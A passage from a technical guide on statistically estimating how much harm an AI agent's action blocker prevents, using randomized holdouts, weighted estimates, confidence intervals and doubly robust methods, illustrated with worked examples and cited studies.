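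The harmless actions don't appear in this calculation, because a *Y*(1) of zero adds no variance. The standard error would still be 445 if the blocker flagged another million of them, so a large log doesn't guarantee a precise estimate.

Severe actions greatly increase the standard error because the formula squares each action's harm. Suppose one of the 2,000 harmful actions would do 500 times as much harm as each of the others. The true total rises from 2,000 to 2,499, but the standard error rises from 445 to about 5,000, twice the total. That action is blocked in 99 quarters out of 100 and adds nothing to the estimate, but in the quarter when it is let through, it adds 50,000.

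When the operator draws at random by session, clustered harms also raise the error, because the operator adds up the harms within each session before squaring the total. If the 2,000 harms came from 500 sessions with four harms each, the variance would be 500 × 4² × 99, or 792,000. The standard error would double to 890.

Almost all of the uncertainty in net harm comes from the passed actions. In the example with workarounds, the harm after blocks adds only about 2 to the variance of 198,000. Actions that do harm whether or not the blocker stops them add at most another 400. We can't calculate that amount exactly because we see only one of each action's two possible outcomes, but here it is too small to matter. The standard error is still about 445, or 25% of the net total of 1,800.

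#### Calculating the error from the log

The company doesn't know that there are 2,000 harmful actions, so it has to estimate the variance too, which it can do by weighting again. Each observed harm contributes *Y*(1)² × (1 − *e*)/*e*, counted 1/*e* times. With 20 observed harms, this gives 20 × 99 × 100 = 198,000, the correct figure.

This estimate of the error is unreliable when the holdout contains few harms. If the company saw 12 by chance instead of 20, it would report 1,200 with a standard error of 345, so an estimate that is too low would also look more precise than it is. At an *e* of 0.1%, there is about a 1 in 7 chance that the holdout contains no harms. The formula then gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero, so the company could wrongly think it had proved its blocker useless. Confidence intervals designed for small counts avoid this mistake.

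The standard error of 445 applies to the actions flagged in this quarter. To estimate the long-run average, a company also has to allow for chance variation in what agents propose. The variance formula from Dudík and colleagues includes a term for this, but in the running example it raises the standard error only from 445 to 447.

### Effective sample size

When *e* varies, the number of actions that ran can be a poor guide to how much the operator has learned. In the last section's mixed design, half of the million flagged actions have an *e* of 10% and half have 0.1%. Of the roughly 50,500 actions that run, about 50,000 come from the first half and count 10 times each. Only about 500 come from the second half and count 1,000 times each, so the operator knows much less about that half.

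*Effective sample size* measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative as the unequally weighted ones. The usual formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the weights add up to 1,000,000 and their squares to 505 million, so the effective sample size is about 1,980. The company lets 50,500 flagged actions run but learns about as much as if it had used a single *e* of 0.2% and let 2,000 run.

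Li shows that in a large log, the effective sample size as a share of all cases is 1 divided by the average of 1/*e*. If every action has the same *e*, this share is *e*, and the effective sample size is the size of the holdout.

The formula uses only the weights and takes no account of harm. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that ignoring the outcome in this way can introduce a substantial error. With an *e* of 1% throughout, the effective sample size is 10,000, which sounds ample, but the estimate depends on 20 harms. With the mixed probabilities it is always 1,980, but the error depends on where the harmful actions are:

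| Where the 2,000 harmful actions are | Standard error | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All among actions with an *e* of 10% | 134 | 7% |
| Half in each group | 1,004 | 50% |
| All among actions with an *e* of 0.1% | 1,413 | 71% |

In the middle row, the company expects to see 100 harms from the first group, which add 10 each to the estimate, and one from the second, which adds 1,000. That one harm makes up half of the estimate. There is about a 37% chance that the draw lets none of the second group's harmful actions run, a 37% chance that it lets one run, and an 18% chance that it lets two run. In those cases, the company would report roughly 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, respectively.

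Pinterest, the image-sharing site, faces this problem every day when it estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its method, in which a risk score makes suspicious images more likely to enter the sample and weighting corrects for this. In a simulation with a less accurate risk score, the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8% and the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the effective sample size hardly changed. Pinterest therefore tracks the number of violations found alongside the effective sample size, and a blocker's operator should do the same with harms.

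Pinterest also flags days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. When its figures move enough to set off an alert, policy experts check the most influential cases before anyone accepts the change as real. This precaution takes little effort and is useful for a blocker too, because one mistaken report of harm about an action with an *e* of 0.1% adds 1,000 to the estimate, as much as 100 mistaken reports about actions with an *e* of 10%.

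### Self-normalized weights

The most common remedy for a noisy weighted estimate is *self-normalization*, also called the Hájek estimator. The operator adds up the weights of the actions that ran, divides that total by the number of flagged actions, and divides the estimate by the result. If 10,200 actions ran instead of the expected 10,000, the weights add up to 1,020,000, which is 2% more than the 1,000,000 flagged actions, so the operator divides the estimate by 1.02. When every action has the same *e*, the corrected estimate equals the harm rate in the holdout multiplied by the number of flagged actions.

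Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give an example that shows how well self-normalization can work. Ten cases all have an outcome of 1. Nine have a 50% chance of being seen, and the tenth has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If four of the nine are seen and the tenth is not, the ordinary weighted average is 0.8. If the tenth is seen too, the average jumps to about 10,000. The self-normalized average is exactly 1 either way, because the tenth case's huge weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

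For rare harm, however, self-normalization barely reduces the standard error. Khan and Ugander's variance formula for large samples replaces *Y*(1)² with the squared difference between *Y*(1) and the average harm. In the running example the average is 0.002, so a harmful action counts as 0.998² instead of 1², and the standard error falls from 445.0 to 444.5.

Self-normalization corrects for chance variation in how many actions run, which is only about 1% here. The 22% error comes from chance variation in how many *harmful* actions run. If 90% of the flagged actions were harmful, the number of harmful actions that run would rise and fall with the total number that run, and self-normalization would cut the standard error by about two-thirds.

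*Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports a much larger benefit in a simulation of ranked lists, where self-normalization reduced the variance of one estimator by 97.9%. It also introduced some bias, because the total of the weights is random, but the overall error fell by about 97%. Khan and Ugander's formula suggests that a reduction this large is possible only when typical outcomes are far from zero relative to how much they vary. Harm from flagged actions usually doesn't meet this condition, because nearly every outcome is zero and a few are far from it.

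Self-normalization is still a reasonable default for a blocker with a single *e*. It has no downside in that case, and *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that it is unbiased when all the probabilities are equal.

A more refined version of self-normalization doesn't help either. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that self-normalizing a large sample is equivalent to subtracting the average outcome from every observation before weighting and adding it back afterward, and shows that another constant may work better than the average. When *e* is the same for every action, however, the average is already the best constant. If each action is either harmful or harmless, subtracting the average removes a share of the variance equal to the harm rate, which is 0.2% in the running example. Subtracting a different number for each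 action, based on a prediction of its harm, can remove far more.

### Capped weights

Another remedy, called *clipping*, caps the weights so that no single harm can dominate the estimate. *Double Clipping* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) proves that this always biases the estimate downward when outcomes can't be negative. With a cap of 20, a harm whose true weight is 100 counts for only a fifth of what it should.

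If the company in the running example capped its weights at 20, its average estimate would fall from 2,000 to 400 and its standard error from 445 to 89. The report would look more precise but miss 80% of the harm. Because every weight is the same, the cap would divide both the estimate and its error by five, so the standard error would still be 22% of the average estimate.

Capping makes more sense when the weights differ. In the mixed design with half the harm in each group, a cap of 500 would leave the weights of 10 alone and halve the weights of 1,000. The average estimate would fall to 1,500, and the typical error, counting both bias and chance variation, would fall from 1,004 to about 713. That is close to the lowest error any cap could give here, but choosing the cap required knowing how the harm was divided between the groups, which the company doesn't know. The capped estimate would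 also understate the harm by an average of 25% every quarter, and collecting more data wouldn't correct this.

Lichtenberg and colleagues try to offset the bias by also raising very small weights. This worked in their simulation, but it can't help here because they raise only weights below 1, and every action in a holdout has a weight of at least 1.

A more transparent approach is to report a range. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which analyzed ad placement on the Bing search engine, drops observations whose weights exceed a limit and then bounds what they could have contributed. The lower bound assumes they contributed nothing, and the upper bound assumes each had the largest possible outcome. The method's predictions from randomized Bing traffic closely matched a live test.

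When harm is rare, the upper end of the range is useless. In the mixed design, dropping the group with an *e* of 0.1% leaves an estimate of 1,000 harms from the other group. The dropped group contains 500,000 actions, any of which might be harmful, so the range runs from 1,000 to 501,000 before the company allows for chance. The lower end may still be useful to a company that only needs to show that its blocker prevents at least several hundred harms a quarter.

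#### A production example: PinSieve

*PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system that uses logged probabilities and capped weights to estimate the violations it misses. PinSieve is a Pinterest model that scores images simpler filters couldn't settle. It automatically passes low-scoring images and sends the rest to human reviewers. Reviewers label most of the images they are sent, but see only an audited sample of those that passed.

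Pinterest therefore doesn't know what is wrong with most of the images it lets through, whereas a blocker's operator doesn't know what the stopped actions would have done. Pinterest's audits are also much safer, because reviewing an image that the system has already passed adds no harm. A blocker's operator has to let a dangerous command run to learn what it does.

The calculation is the same in both cases. PinSieve logs each image's probability of an audit and weights each violation found in an audit by 1 divided by that probability. The estimated miss rate is the weighted count of violations among passed images divided by the weighted count among all images. Gao and colleagues report that PinSieve passed 41.99% of the images it scored, up from 20.48% under the previous system, with a slightly lower estimated miss rate.

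They cap extreme weights, and they also calculate the rate without weights as a check. Both steps tend to make the miss rate look lower. Suppose that reviewers find 100 violations among the images sent to them, and that another 20 pass with a 5% chance of an audit. Auditors would typically find one of the 20. The miss rate is 17% with its full weight of 20, 9% with a cap of 10, and 1% with no weighting. (These numbers are invented.)

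Gao and colleagues don't publish the audit rate, the cap or an error bar, so it is hard to tell how much the cap lowered the miss rate, or whether the slight improvement over the old system is more than chance. The increase in images passed is more certain, because the system can count those directly. An operator who applies PinSieve's approach to a blocker should publish both the capped and uncapped estimates, with their standard errors.

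### A limit that applies to every method

The usual remedies do little, and Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) prove in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* that no formula can avoid the basic problem unless it relies on assumptions about the outcomes.

Their result is a *minimax* bound. For any method of estimation, they consider the pattern of outcomes on which that method does worst, and then ask how small the best method can make this worst-case error. They assume only that each action's average outcome lies between zero and a known maximum *M*, and that the random variation around that average has a variance of at most σ². They also assume that no two cases are exactly alike. For a blocker with *n* flagged actions and a single *e*, the mean squared error of the estimated average harm is then at least

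(σ² + *M*²) / (700 × *n* × *e*)

in the worst case. The product *n* × *e* is the expected size of the holdout. With a fixed number of flagged actions, cutting *e* tenfold therefore makes the smallest achievable squared error ten times larger, and the error itself about three times larger. The weighted estimate's error grows at the same rate.

The proof uses cases in which each action's harm is fixed in advance but is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Knowing one action's outcome then doesn't help predict whether a similar-looking action is harmful, so any patterns a method finds in the holdout don't carry over to the blocked actions.

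The bound requires a fairly large log, a limitation that *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes. A million flagged actions with an *e* of 1% is easily enough. If *M* is 1 and there is no random variation, every method has a worst-case error of at least 378 harmful actions under the bound. The weighted estimate's worst-case error is 9,950, which occurs if all million flagged actions are harmful. The gap leaves room for a method that is better by some constant factor, but that method's worst-case error would still grow as *e* shrinks.

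The figure of 378 doesn't apply directly to the running example, although the weighted estimate's error there happens to be similar, at 445. The worst case allows for any number of harmful actions, but a company that is confident harm is rare has already made an assumption about outcomes.

Other assumptions can help more. If the million flagged actions were 50 commands repeated many times, and each command always had the same result, the holdout would show the result of nearly every command and the company could calculate the total almost exactly. In Wang and colleagues' bound, the term with *M*² disappears when cases repeat often enough, leaving only the term for random variation. That term could still be large for a blocker, since the same deletion command may be harmless on one customer's machine and disastrous on another's.

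Most flagged actions partly resemble one another. A model can use these similarities to predict harm from the command, its target and the user's instructions. Wang and colleagues show that even a moderately accurate model makes the weighted estimate more precise.

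## Work out how large the holdout must be for rare or severe harm

If *H* of the flagged actions would do harm and each harm counts as 1, the variance formula in the last section gives a relative standard error of

√((1 − *e*) / (*e* × *H*))

When *e* is small, this is about 1/√(*e* × *H*), where *e* × *H* is the number of harms the company expects to let through.

| Relative standard error | Harms the company must let through |
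|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 16 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 5% | 400 |

Health statisticians use the same rule for deaths. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, explains that for data up to 2022, the US National Center for Health Statistics withheld any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, which corresponds to a relative standard error of about 23%. The running example, with 20 harms, would just have met that threshold. The center now publishes rates based on as few as 10 deaths if the 95% confidence interval is no wider than 160% of the estimate.

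The rule doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If 0.2% of flagged actions would do harm, a company has to let about 8,000 run to see 16 harms. A company with a million flagged actions a quarter would set *e* to 0.8%, and one with 100 million could set it to 0.008%. The larger company gives up a much smaller share of its protection (16 harms out of 200,000 instead of 16 out of 2,000), but its customers still suffer 16 harms.

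### Choosing the pass-through probability or the duration

The rule gives a short procedure for planning a holdout:

1. Guess what share of flagged actions would do harm, using past incidents, sandbox runs or a small pilot.
2. Choose a relative standard error *r*. The number of harms needed is 1/*r*².
3. Divide that number by the guessed harm rate to get the number of flagged actions that must run.
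4. Divide again by the number of actions flagged in the period to get *e*. If that *e* is too high to be acceptable, fix a lower one and solve for a longer period.

Step 2 also gives the amount of real damage the company is planning to allow, so whoever is responsible for that damage should agree to the number before the holdout starts.

The guess in step 1 may be badly wrong. Suppose the company expects a harm rate of 0.2% and sets *e* to 0.8%. If the true rate is 0.02%, it will see only one or two harms and the relative standard error will be 79%. If the true rate is 2%, it will let through 160 harms instead of the 16 it planned for.

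One protection is to end the holdout at the 16th harm instead of on a fixed date. The estimated harm rate is then 15 divided by one less than the number of actions that ran. Dividing 16 by the number that ran would overstate the rate by about 7% on average, because the holdout always ends on a harm. Some harms come to light late, so the final count may exceed 16.

Breaking the estimate down by tool takes more harms. For a 25% error on each of five tools, a company needs 16 harms from each, or 80 in all. Comparisons over time need even more. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) gives the required sample size as proportional to *c*²/*f*², where *f* is the fractional change to detect and *c* is the standard deviation of the outcome divided by its mean. For rare harms of equal severity, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall from one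 quarter to the next requires about 1,500 harms in the first quarter's holdout, while the same chance of detecting a halving requires about 50. Most companies will therefore be able to notice only large changes.

#### A rare case

If only 1 in 100,000 flagged actions would do harm, the company has to let 1.6 million of them run to see 16 harms. With *e* at 1%, that takes 160 million flagged actions in total. At the block rate Anthropic published for auto mode, those would come from about 40 billion reviewed calls.

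The company in the running example flags a million actions a quarter, so it would need 40 years. Raising *e* to 10% would cut this to four years. Even with its blocker off, the company would see only 10 harms a quarter and need about five months to reach 16. A holdout can't measure harm this rare to within 25% at any ordinary company, though it can still rule out much higher rates.

### What it means to see no harm

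In the rare case, a 1% holdout contains no harm in about 90% of quarters. The estimate is then zero, but the true number could be much higher.

When a holdout shows no harm, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the true rate of harm. If a share *p* of flagged actions would do harm, the chance that *n* of them run without doing any is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. A holdout with no harm would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives an example in which the risk could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients without an adverse event.

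If 10,000 actions are passed and none causes harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.03%, or 300 would-be harms among a million flagged actions. Dividing 3 by the pass-through probability *e* gives the same limit more quickly. The limit is 300 when *e* is 1% and 3,000 when *e* is 0.1%, however many actions the blocker flags.

After four quarters without harm, the limit of 300 applies to their combined total, which averages 75 a quarter. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every harm. If they miss a fifth of harms, the limit for a single quarter rises from 300 to 375.

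### Confidence intervals for a small number of harms

A company that has seen 20 harms can report an estimate of 2,000, but it also needs to report the uncertainty. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 1,130 to 2,870. This *normal interval* assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the truth. Small counts scatter unevenly because they can't fall below zero but can go well above the average.

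An *exact Poisson interval* avoids the assumption. The Poisson distribution describes how counts of rare, independent events vary. The interval's lower limit is the true value that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing 20 or more harms, and its upper limit is the value that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing 20 or fewer. CDC's *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors* lists the multipliers for both limits at every count from 1 to 99. For 20 events the multipliers are 0.611 and 1.544, so the interval runs from about 1,220 to 3,090.

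The table compares the two intervals with *e* at 1%.

| Harms in the holdout | Estimate | Exact Poisson interval | Normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 369 | 0 to 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 62 to 877 | −38 to 638 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,220 to 3,090 | 1,130 to 2,870 |
| 99 | 9,900 | 8,050 to 12,050 | 7,960 to 11,840 |

The upper limit in the first row is 369 rather than 300 because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

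With 20 harms the intervals look similar, but a company using the normal one will understate its blocker's value more often than it overstates it. If the true total is 2,000, the holdout contains 12 or fewer harms in about 4% of quarters, and the whole normal interval then lies below 2,000. The whole interval lies above 2,000 in only about 1% of quarters.

These two error rates add up to roughly the promised 5%, so a check of the total error rate would miss the problem. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Normality* that this happens generally in A/B tests with lopsided data. The error rate is too high at one end and too low at the other by nearly the same amount.

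#### When a normal interval is safe

Kochanek and colleagues consider the normal interval good enough from about 100 deaths. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives a stricter rule of at least 355 × *s*² observations in each group, where *s* is the *skewness*, a measure of how lopsided the outcomes are. With that many observations, the chance that the true value lies beyond any one end of a 95% interval stays between 2% and 3%. Revenue per user on the Bing search engine had a skewness of 17.9, so by this rule each group needed 114,000 users.

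For an outcome that is either harmful or harmless, and rarely harmful, *s*² is about 1 divided by the harm rate. In the running example, *s*² is about 497, so the company would need about 176,000 passed actions, of which roughly 350 would do harm. At an even lower harm rate, the company would need more passed actions, but the number that do harm would stay at about 355.

Gong and colleagues extend this kind of rule to experiments with groups of unequal size, such as a 1% holdout compared with the 99% of flagged actions that a company blocked. If both groups had the same harm rate, as in the running example, their simpler formula would require about 70 harms in the holdout to keep the error rate at each end within one percentage point of 2.5%. They find that a reliable test needs hundreds of millions of observations for some measures on a large video platform, such as the number of fans following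 a streamer.

They also offer a correction for smaller samples, based on skewness and tail heaviness, which worked well in their tests on platform data. But a blocker's operator would have to estimate both quantities from the same handful of harms. For simple counts, the exact interval is easier and doesn't require either estimate.

### Intervals when the weights differ

The exact Poisson interval works only if every observed harm has the same weight. If *e* varies, the estimate is a sum of counts multiplied by different weights, and no exact interval is known.

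Cancer researchers have the same problem when they compare populations with different age structures, because they multiply the cases in each age group by a different weight. Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, proposed a solution based on the gamma distribution, a distribution for positive quantities with a long right tail. For a blocker it works as follows:

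1. Add up the weights of the observed harms. This is the estimate, *y*.
2. Add up the squares of those weights. This is the estimated variance, *v*.
3. For the lower limit, take the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean *y* and variance *v*.
4. Let *w* be the largest weight any harm could have had, whether or not such a harm occurred. For the upper limit, take the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean *y* + *w* and variance *v* + *w*².

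The last step in effect adds one more harm with the largest weight, in case the holdout missed one. When all the weights are equal, the method gives the exact Poisson interval.

This makes a large difference in the mixed design from the last section, where half of the 2,000 harmful actions have a weight of 10 and half have a weight of 1,000. In more than a third of quarters, the holdout contains none of the harmful actions with a weight of 1,000.

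| Harms in the holdout | Estimate | Normal interval | Gamma interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of weight 10, none of weight 1,000 | 1,000 | 810 to 1,190 | 810 to 4,400 |
| 100 of weight 10, one of weight 1,000 | 2,000 | 30 to 3,970 | 540 to 6,350 |

In the first row, the normal interval looks precise but excludes the true total of 2,000, which the gamma interval includes. Both gamma intervals are wider than 160% of their estimates, so the National Center for Health Statistics would withhold both estimates even though each is based on at least 100 events. Withholding such estimates seems right for a blocker too.

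The *bootstrap*, a popular method, would not have helped. It draws many new samples at random from the observed data and uses the spread of their estimates as the interval. If the holdout contains no harm of weight 1,000, none of these samples can contain one, and the interval stays close to 1,000. If the holdout contains no harms at all, every sample gives an estimate of zero.

Fay and Feuer tested a formula that approximates the bootstrap, using Michigan records of babies with Down syndrome who were their mother's fifth child or later. There were 740 cases, but none among the 327 births to mothers under 20. Because there were so few births in that age group, a single case there would have had more than 30 times the weight of a case in any other age group, and would have raised the rate from 75.5 to 110.2 per 100,000 births.

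The upper limit was 84.6 with the bootstrap formula and 188.3 with the gamma method. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, the true rate never exceeded the gamma limit, but it exceeded the bootstrap limit 16% of the time, when it should have done so no more than 2.5% of the time.

That result also shows that the gamma method's intervals can be wider than necessary. *Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates* (Tiwari, Clegg and Zou) proposes a modified version that was more efficient in simulations. The original is still a sensible default, since *Evaluation of the National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards* (Talih, Irimata and colleagues, 2023) found that it kept its nominal coverage in simulations.

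*ageadjust.direct*, by Fay and Aragon, provides a function in the statistical language R that computes the interval. An operator can use it by treating each band of *e* as an age group, with the actions that ran as its population and all the flagged actions in the band as the standard population. The function returns a harm rate, which the operator multiplies by the number of flagged actions.

Newer methods designed for weighted logs can also be unreliable when the data are sparse. Ouyang, Gong and Bondell (2026) report in *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* that one established type of interval is poorly calibrated in small and medium samples, because it relies on an approximation that holds only in large ones. They propose a Bayesian replacement.

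### Watching the holdout while it runs

All these intervals assume that the company chose the length of the holdout in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, someone will check the results every day and want to stop early if the harm is worse than expected.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval becomes unreliable if an analyst checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look clear. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an analyst who finds an interval inconclusive, collects more data and looks again. The sample size then depends on the results, so the 95% guarantee no longer holds, and each further look adds another chance of a misleading result.

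A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary interval, whose guarantee covers a single sample size fixed beforehand. With a confidence sequence, the company can check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

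Waudby-Smith and colleagues build theirs from imaginary bets. Take a candidate value, say 5,000 would-be harms among the million flagged actions, or an average of 0.005 per action. Start with a stake of $1 and bet against the candidate at every flagged action, so that the stake is multiplied each time by

1 + λ × (*R* × *Y*(1)/*e* − 0.005)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the outcome is known and small enough that the stake can't go negative. If 0.005 is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A stake that does reach $20 is therefore good evidence against the candidate, and the company can rule it out. Bets that the average is higher than the candidate rule out values that are too low, and bets in the other direction rule out values that are too high. A two-sided sequence needs both and splits the 5% between them, so each stake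 must reach $40.

This method suits a holdout well because *e* can change during the run, even in response to earlier results, and the company doesn't need to know the largest weight in advance. The method requires outcomes between 0 and 1. Harmful-or-harmless outcomes meet this condition, but a company would have to cap and rescale dollar losses.

Some confidence sequences are far too wide for this purpose. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, use one to decide when to stop human audits of a language model's scores. They weight each audit by its known probability and prove that the guarantee still holds when audit results arrive late, as reports of harm often do. But the width of their interval depends on the largest possible weighted outcome. With *e* at 1% and a million flagged actions, such an interval would extend more than 100,000 harms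 above an estimate of 2,000. The betting method's width depends instead on the variation in the data, which for rare harm is much smaller than the worst case.

For simple counts, *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) gives a formula that is easier to compute. It excludes a candidate harm rate once a range of alternatives explains the data 20 times better. If the company centers the alternatives on its original guess of 0.2%, then after 10,000 passed actions and 20 harms the interval is about 930 to 3,680, roughly one and a half times as wide as the exact interval of 1,220 to 3,090.

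The extra width lets the company stop a holdout that is going badly. Lindon and Malek had a similar use in mind, where a company releases new software to a random group of users and withdraws it as soon as errors rise. Suppose the company in the running example has guessed a harm rate of 0.2% and the true rate is 2%. Using the formula, it could typically reject the guess after about six harms, in the first few days. If it waited until the end of the quarter, it would let through about 200 harms.

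### When some harms are far more severe

So far every harm has counted the same. Suppose instead that 1,990 of the 2,000 harmful actions would each cost $1,000 and the other 10 would each cost $1,000,000. The true total is about $12 million. The variance of the estimate is 99 times the sum of the squared losses, so the standard error is about $31 million.

Even that figure overstates how reliable the estimate is, because the chance that none of the 10 severe actions runs is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%.

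| Severe harms in the holdout | Share of quarters | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | $2 million |
| One | 9.1% | $102 million |
| Two or more | 0.4% | $202 million or more |

The estimate is unbiased because these possibilities average out to $12 million, but no single quarter's estimate is close to $12 million. In a typical quarter, the company sees about 20 harms of $1,000 each. It reports $2 million, with a standard error of about $440,000 and a 95% interval from $1.1 million to $2.9 million. Nothing in the log shows that five-sixths of the harm is missing. Intervals calculated this way contain the true total in only about 10% of quarters.

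The sizing rule can take severity into account. Let *c* be the standard deviation of the losses among harmful actions, divided by their mean. The number of harms the company must let through rises from 1/*r*² to

(1 + *c*²) / *r*²

If all harms are equal, *c* is zero and the formula reduces to the original rule. If the standard deviation of the losses equals their average, *c* is 1 and the company needs twice as many harms. Here 1 + *c*² is about 139, so a 25% error would require about 2,200 harms, more than the 2,000 that exist. The formula overstates the number needed when *e* is large, because it leaves out the factor 1 − *e*. With that factor included, the company would still have to let through 53% of its flagged actions and accept about $6.3 million of damage a quarter.

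The gamma interval reflects the uncertainty better, if the company is willing to name the largest loss a single action could cause. With a maximum of $1 million and an *e* of 1%, the largest possible weight is $100 million. In the typical quarter, the interval then runs from about $1.2 million to $370 million. It contains the true total, but its upper end depends almost entirely on the assumed maximum and would rise to about $3.7 billion if that maximum were $10 million.

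#### Losses with no natural limit

The example has just two sizes of loss, but real losses may vary much more widely, with no clear maximum. Suppose every harm costs at least $1,000, and the chance of a harm costing more than *x* dollars is (1,000/*x*)^1.5. Half of all harms then cost less than about $1,600, and the average is $3,000. But the largest of 20 harms will typically cost around $7,000, the largest of 2,000 around $160,000, and the largest of 2 million around $16 million.

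The variance of such a distribution is infinite. Any actual list of losses has a finite variance, but it keeps growing as the list gets longer, because eventually a new loss dwarfs all the earlier ones. The *c* in the sizing rule therefore never stabilizes, so you can't use a pilot holdout to work out how many harms the full one will need. More data still reduces the error, but slowly. With an exponent of 1.5, halving the error takes about eight times as many harms instead of the usual four. With an exponent of 1 or less, even the average is infinite, and no amount of data would give a stable estimate of it.

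More sophisticated intervals have the same problem. Waudby-Smith and colleagues can guarantee that their interval narrows at the usual rate only if the weighted outcomes have finite variance. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) handles outcomes with no upper limit, but its confidence sequence uses a bound on their variance. The formulas from Gong and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the fourth power of the outcome has a finite average. A company can satisfy all of these conditions by assuming a maximum loss, but its results will then depend on that assumption.

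#### Reporting counts and severity separately

A single dollar total therefore mixes something the holdout measures fairly well with something it hardly measures at all. It is better to report the number of harms, the losses up to a stated cap, and the number of harms above the cap as three separate figures. In the typical quarter, with a cap of $10,000 per action, the report would look like this:

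| Quantity | Estimate | 95% range | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 2,000 | 1,220 to 3,090 | 2,000 |
| Losses, counting at most $10,000 per action | $2.0 million | $1.2 million to $3.1 million | $2.09 million |
| Harms costing more than $10,000 | 0 | Up to 300 | 10 |

Kohavi and colleagues used a similar cap on Bing, counting at most $10 of revenue per user per week. This reduced the skewness from about 18 to about 5 and the required sample from 114,000 users to 9,700. In the blocker example, the cap reduces the relative standard error of the dollar figure from over 260% to 26%. But the capped figure leaves out $9.9 million of the $12 million, so the company should never present it as the total harm prevented. The company should also choose the cap before seeing the results, since it could otherwise pick one that removes an inconvenient loss.

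In the last row of the table, a limit of 300 harms at $1 million each allows for up to $300 million in severe losses, though the true figure is $10 million. The holdout can't narrow this gap much at a reasonable cost. Even if the flagged actions included 100 severe ones instead of 10, a 1% holdout would include none of them in 37% of quarters.

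## Add a prediction of each action's outcome

The weighted estimate does not use the 990,000 blocked actions. To include them, the operator can use an *outcome model*, which predicts the harm of every flagged action from its logged command, target and context. The operator then adds up the predictions and uses the holdout to correct the total.

Suppose the company in the running example applies an automatic check to all one million flagged actions, and the check marks 1,778 as harmful. Among the 10,000 or so actions that run, the company finds 4 harmful actions that the check missed and 2 marked actions that did no harm. Each mistake represents 100 such mistakes among all the flagged actions, so the estimate is 1,778 + 400 − 200, or 1,978 harmful actions.

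This is a *doubly robust estimate*. If *g* is the predicted harm of an action, the estimate is the sum, over all flagged actions, of

*g* + *R* × (*Y*(1) − *g*) / *e*

As before, *R* is 1 if the action runs and 0 if it doesn't. A blocked action adds only its prediction. An action that runs adds its prediction plus 1/*e* times the prediction's error.

### Why a poor model doesn't bias the estimate

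The action runs with probability *e*, so its average contribution is

*g* + *e* × (*Y*(1) − *g*)/*e* = *Y*(1)

The prediction cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for any model, as long as the log records *e* correctly and the predictions don't depend on which actions ran or what they did.

A poor model can still make the estimate much less precise. The variance from each action is now

(*Y*(1) − *g*)² × (1 − *e*)/*e*

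which is the earlier formula with the squared prediction error in place of the squared harm. A model that predicts zero for every action gives the ordinary weighted estimate, with a standard error of 445. A model that predicts harm for all million actions also gives the right answer on average, because the correction subtracts about 998,000. But its standard error is about 9,940, five times the true total.

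Harm after blocks doesn't need a model, since it contributes almost nothing to the error of the net estimate.

### Origins and early tests

The formula goes back to survey statistics in the 1970s. Dudík, Langford and Li applied it to logs of automated decisions, such as which ad to show, in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). They proved that the bias is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the logged probability. The estimate is called doubly robust because the bias is zero if either error is zero.

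This gives some protection against logging faults. In the earlier example, where the log shows a 1% chance but the true chance is 1.5%, the ordinary weighted estimate is 3,000. The doubly robust estimate averages about 2,110 when it uses the check above, whose own total of 1,778 is nearly right.

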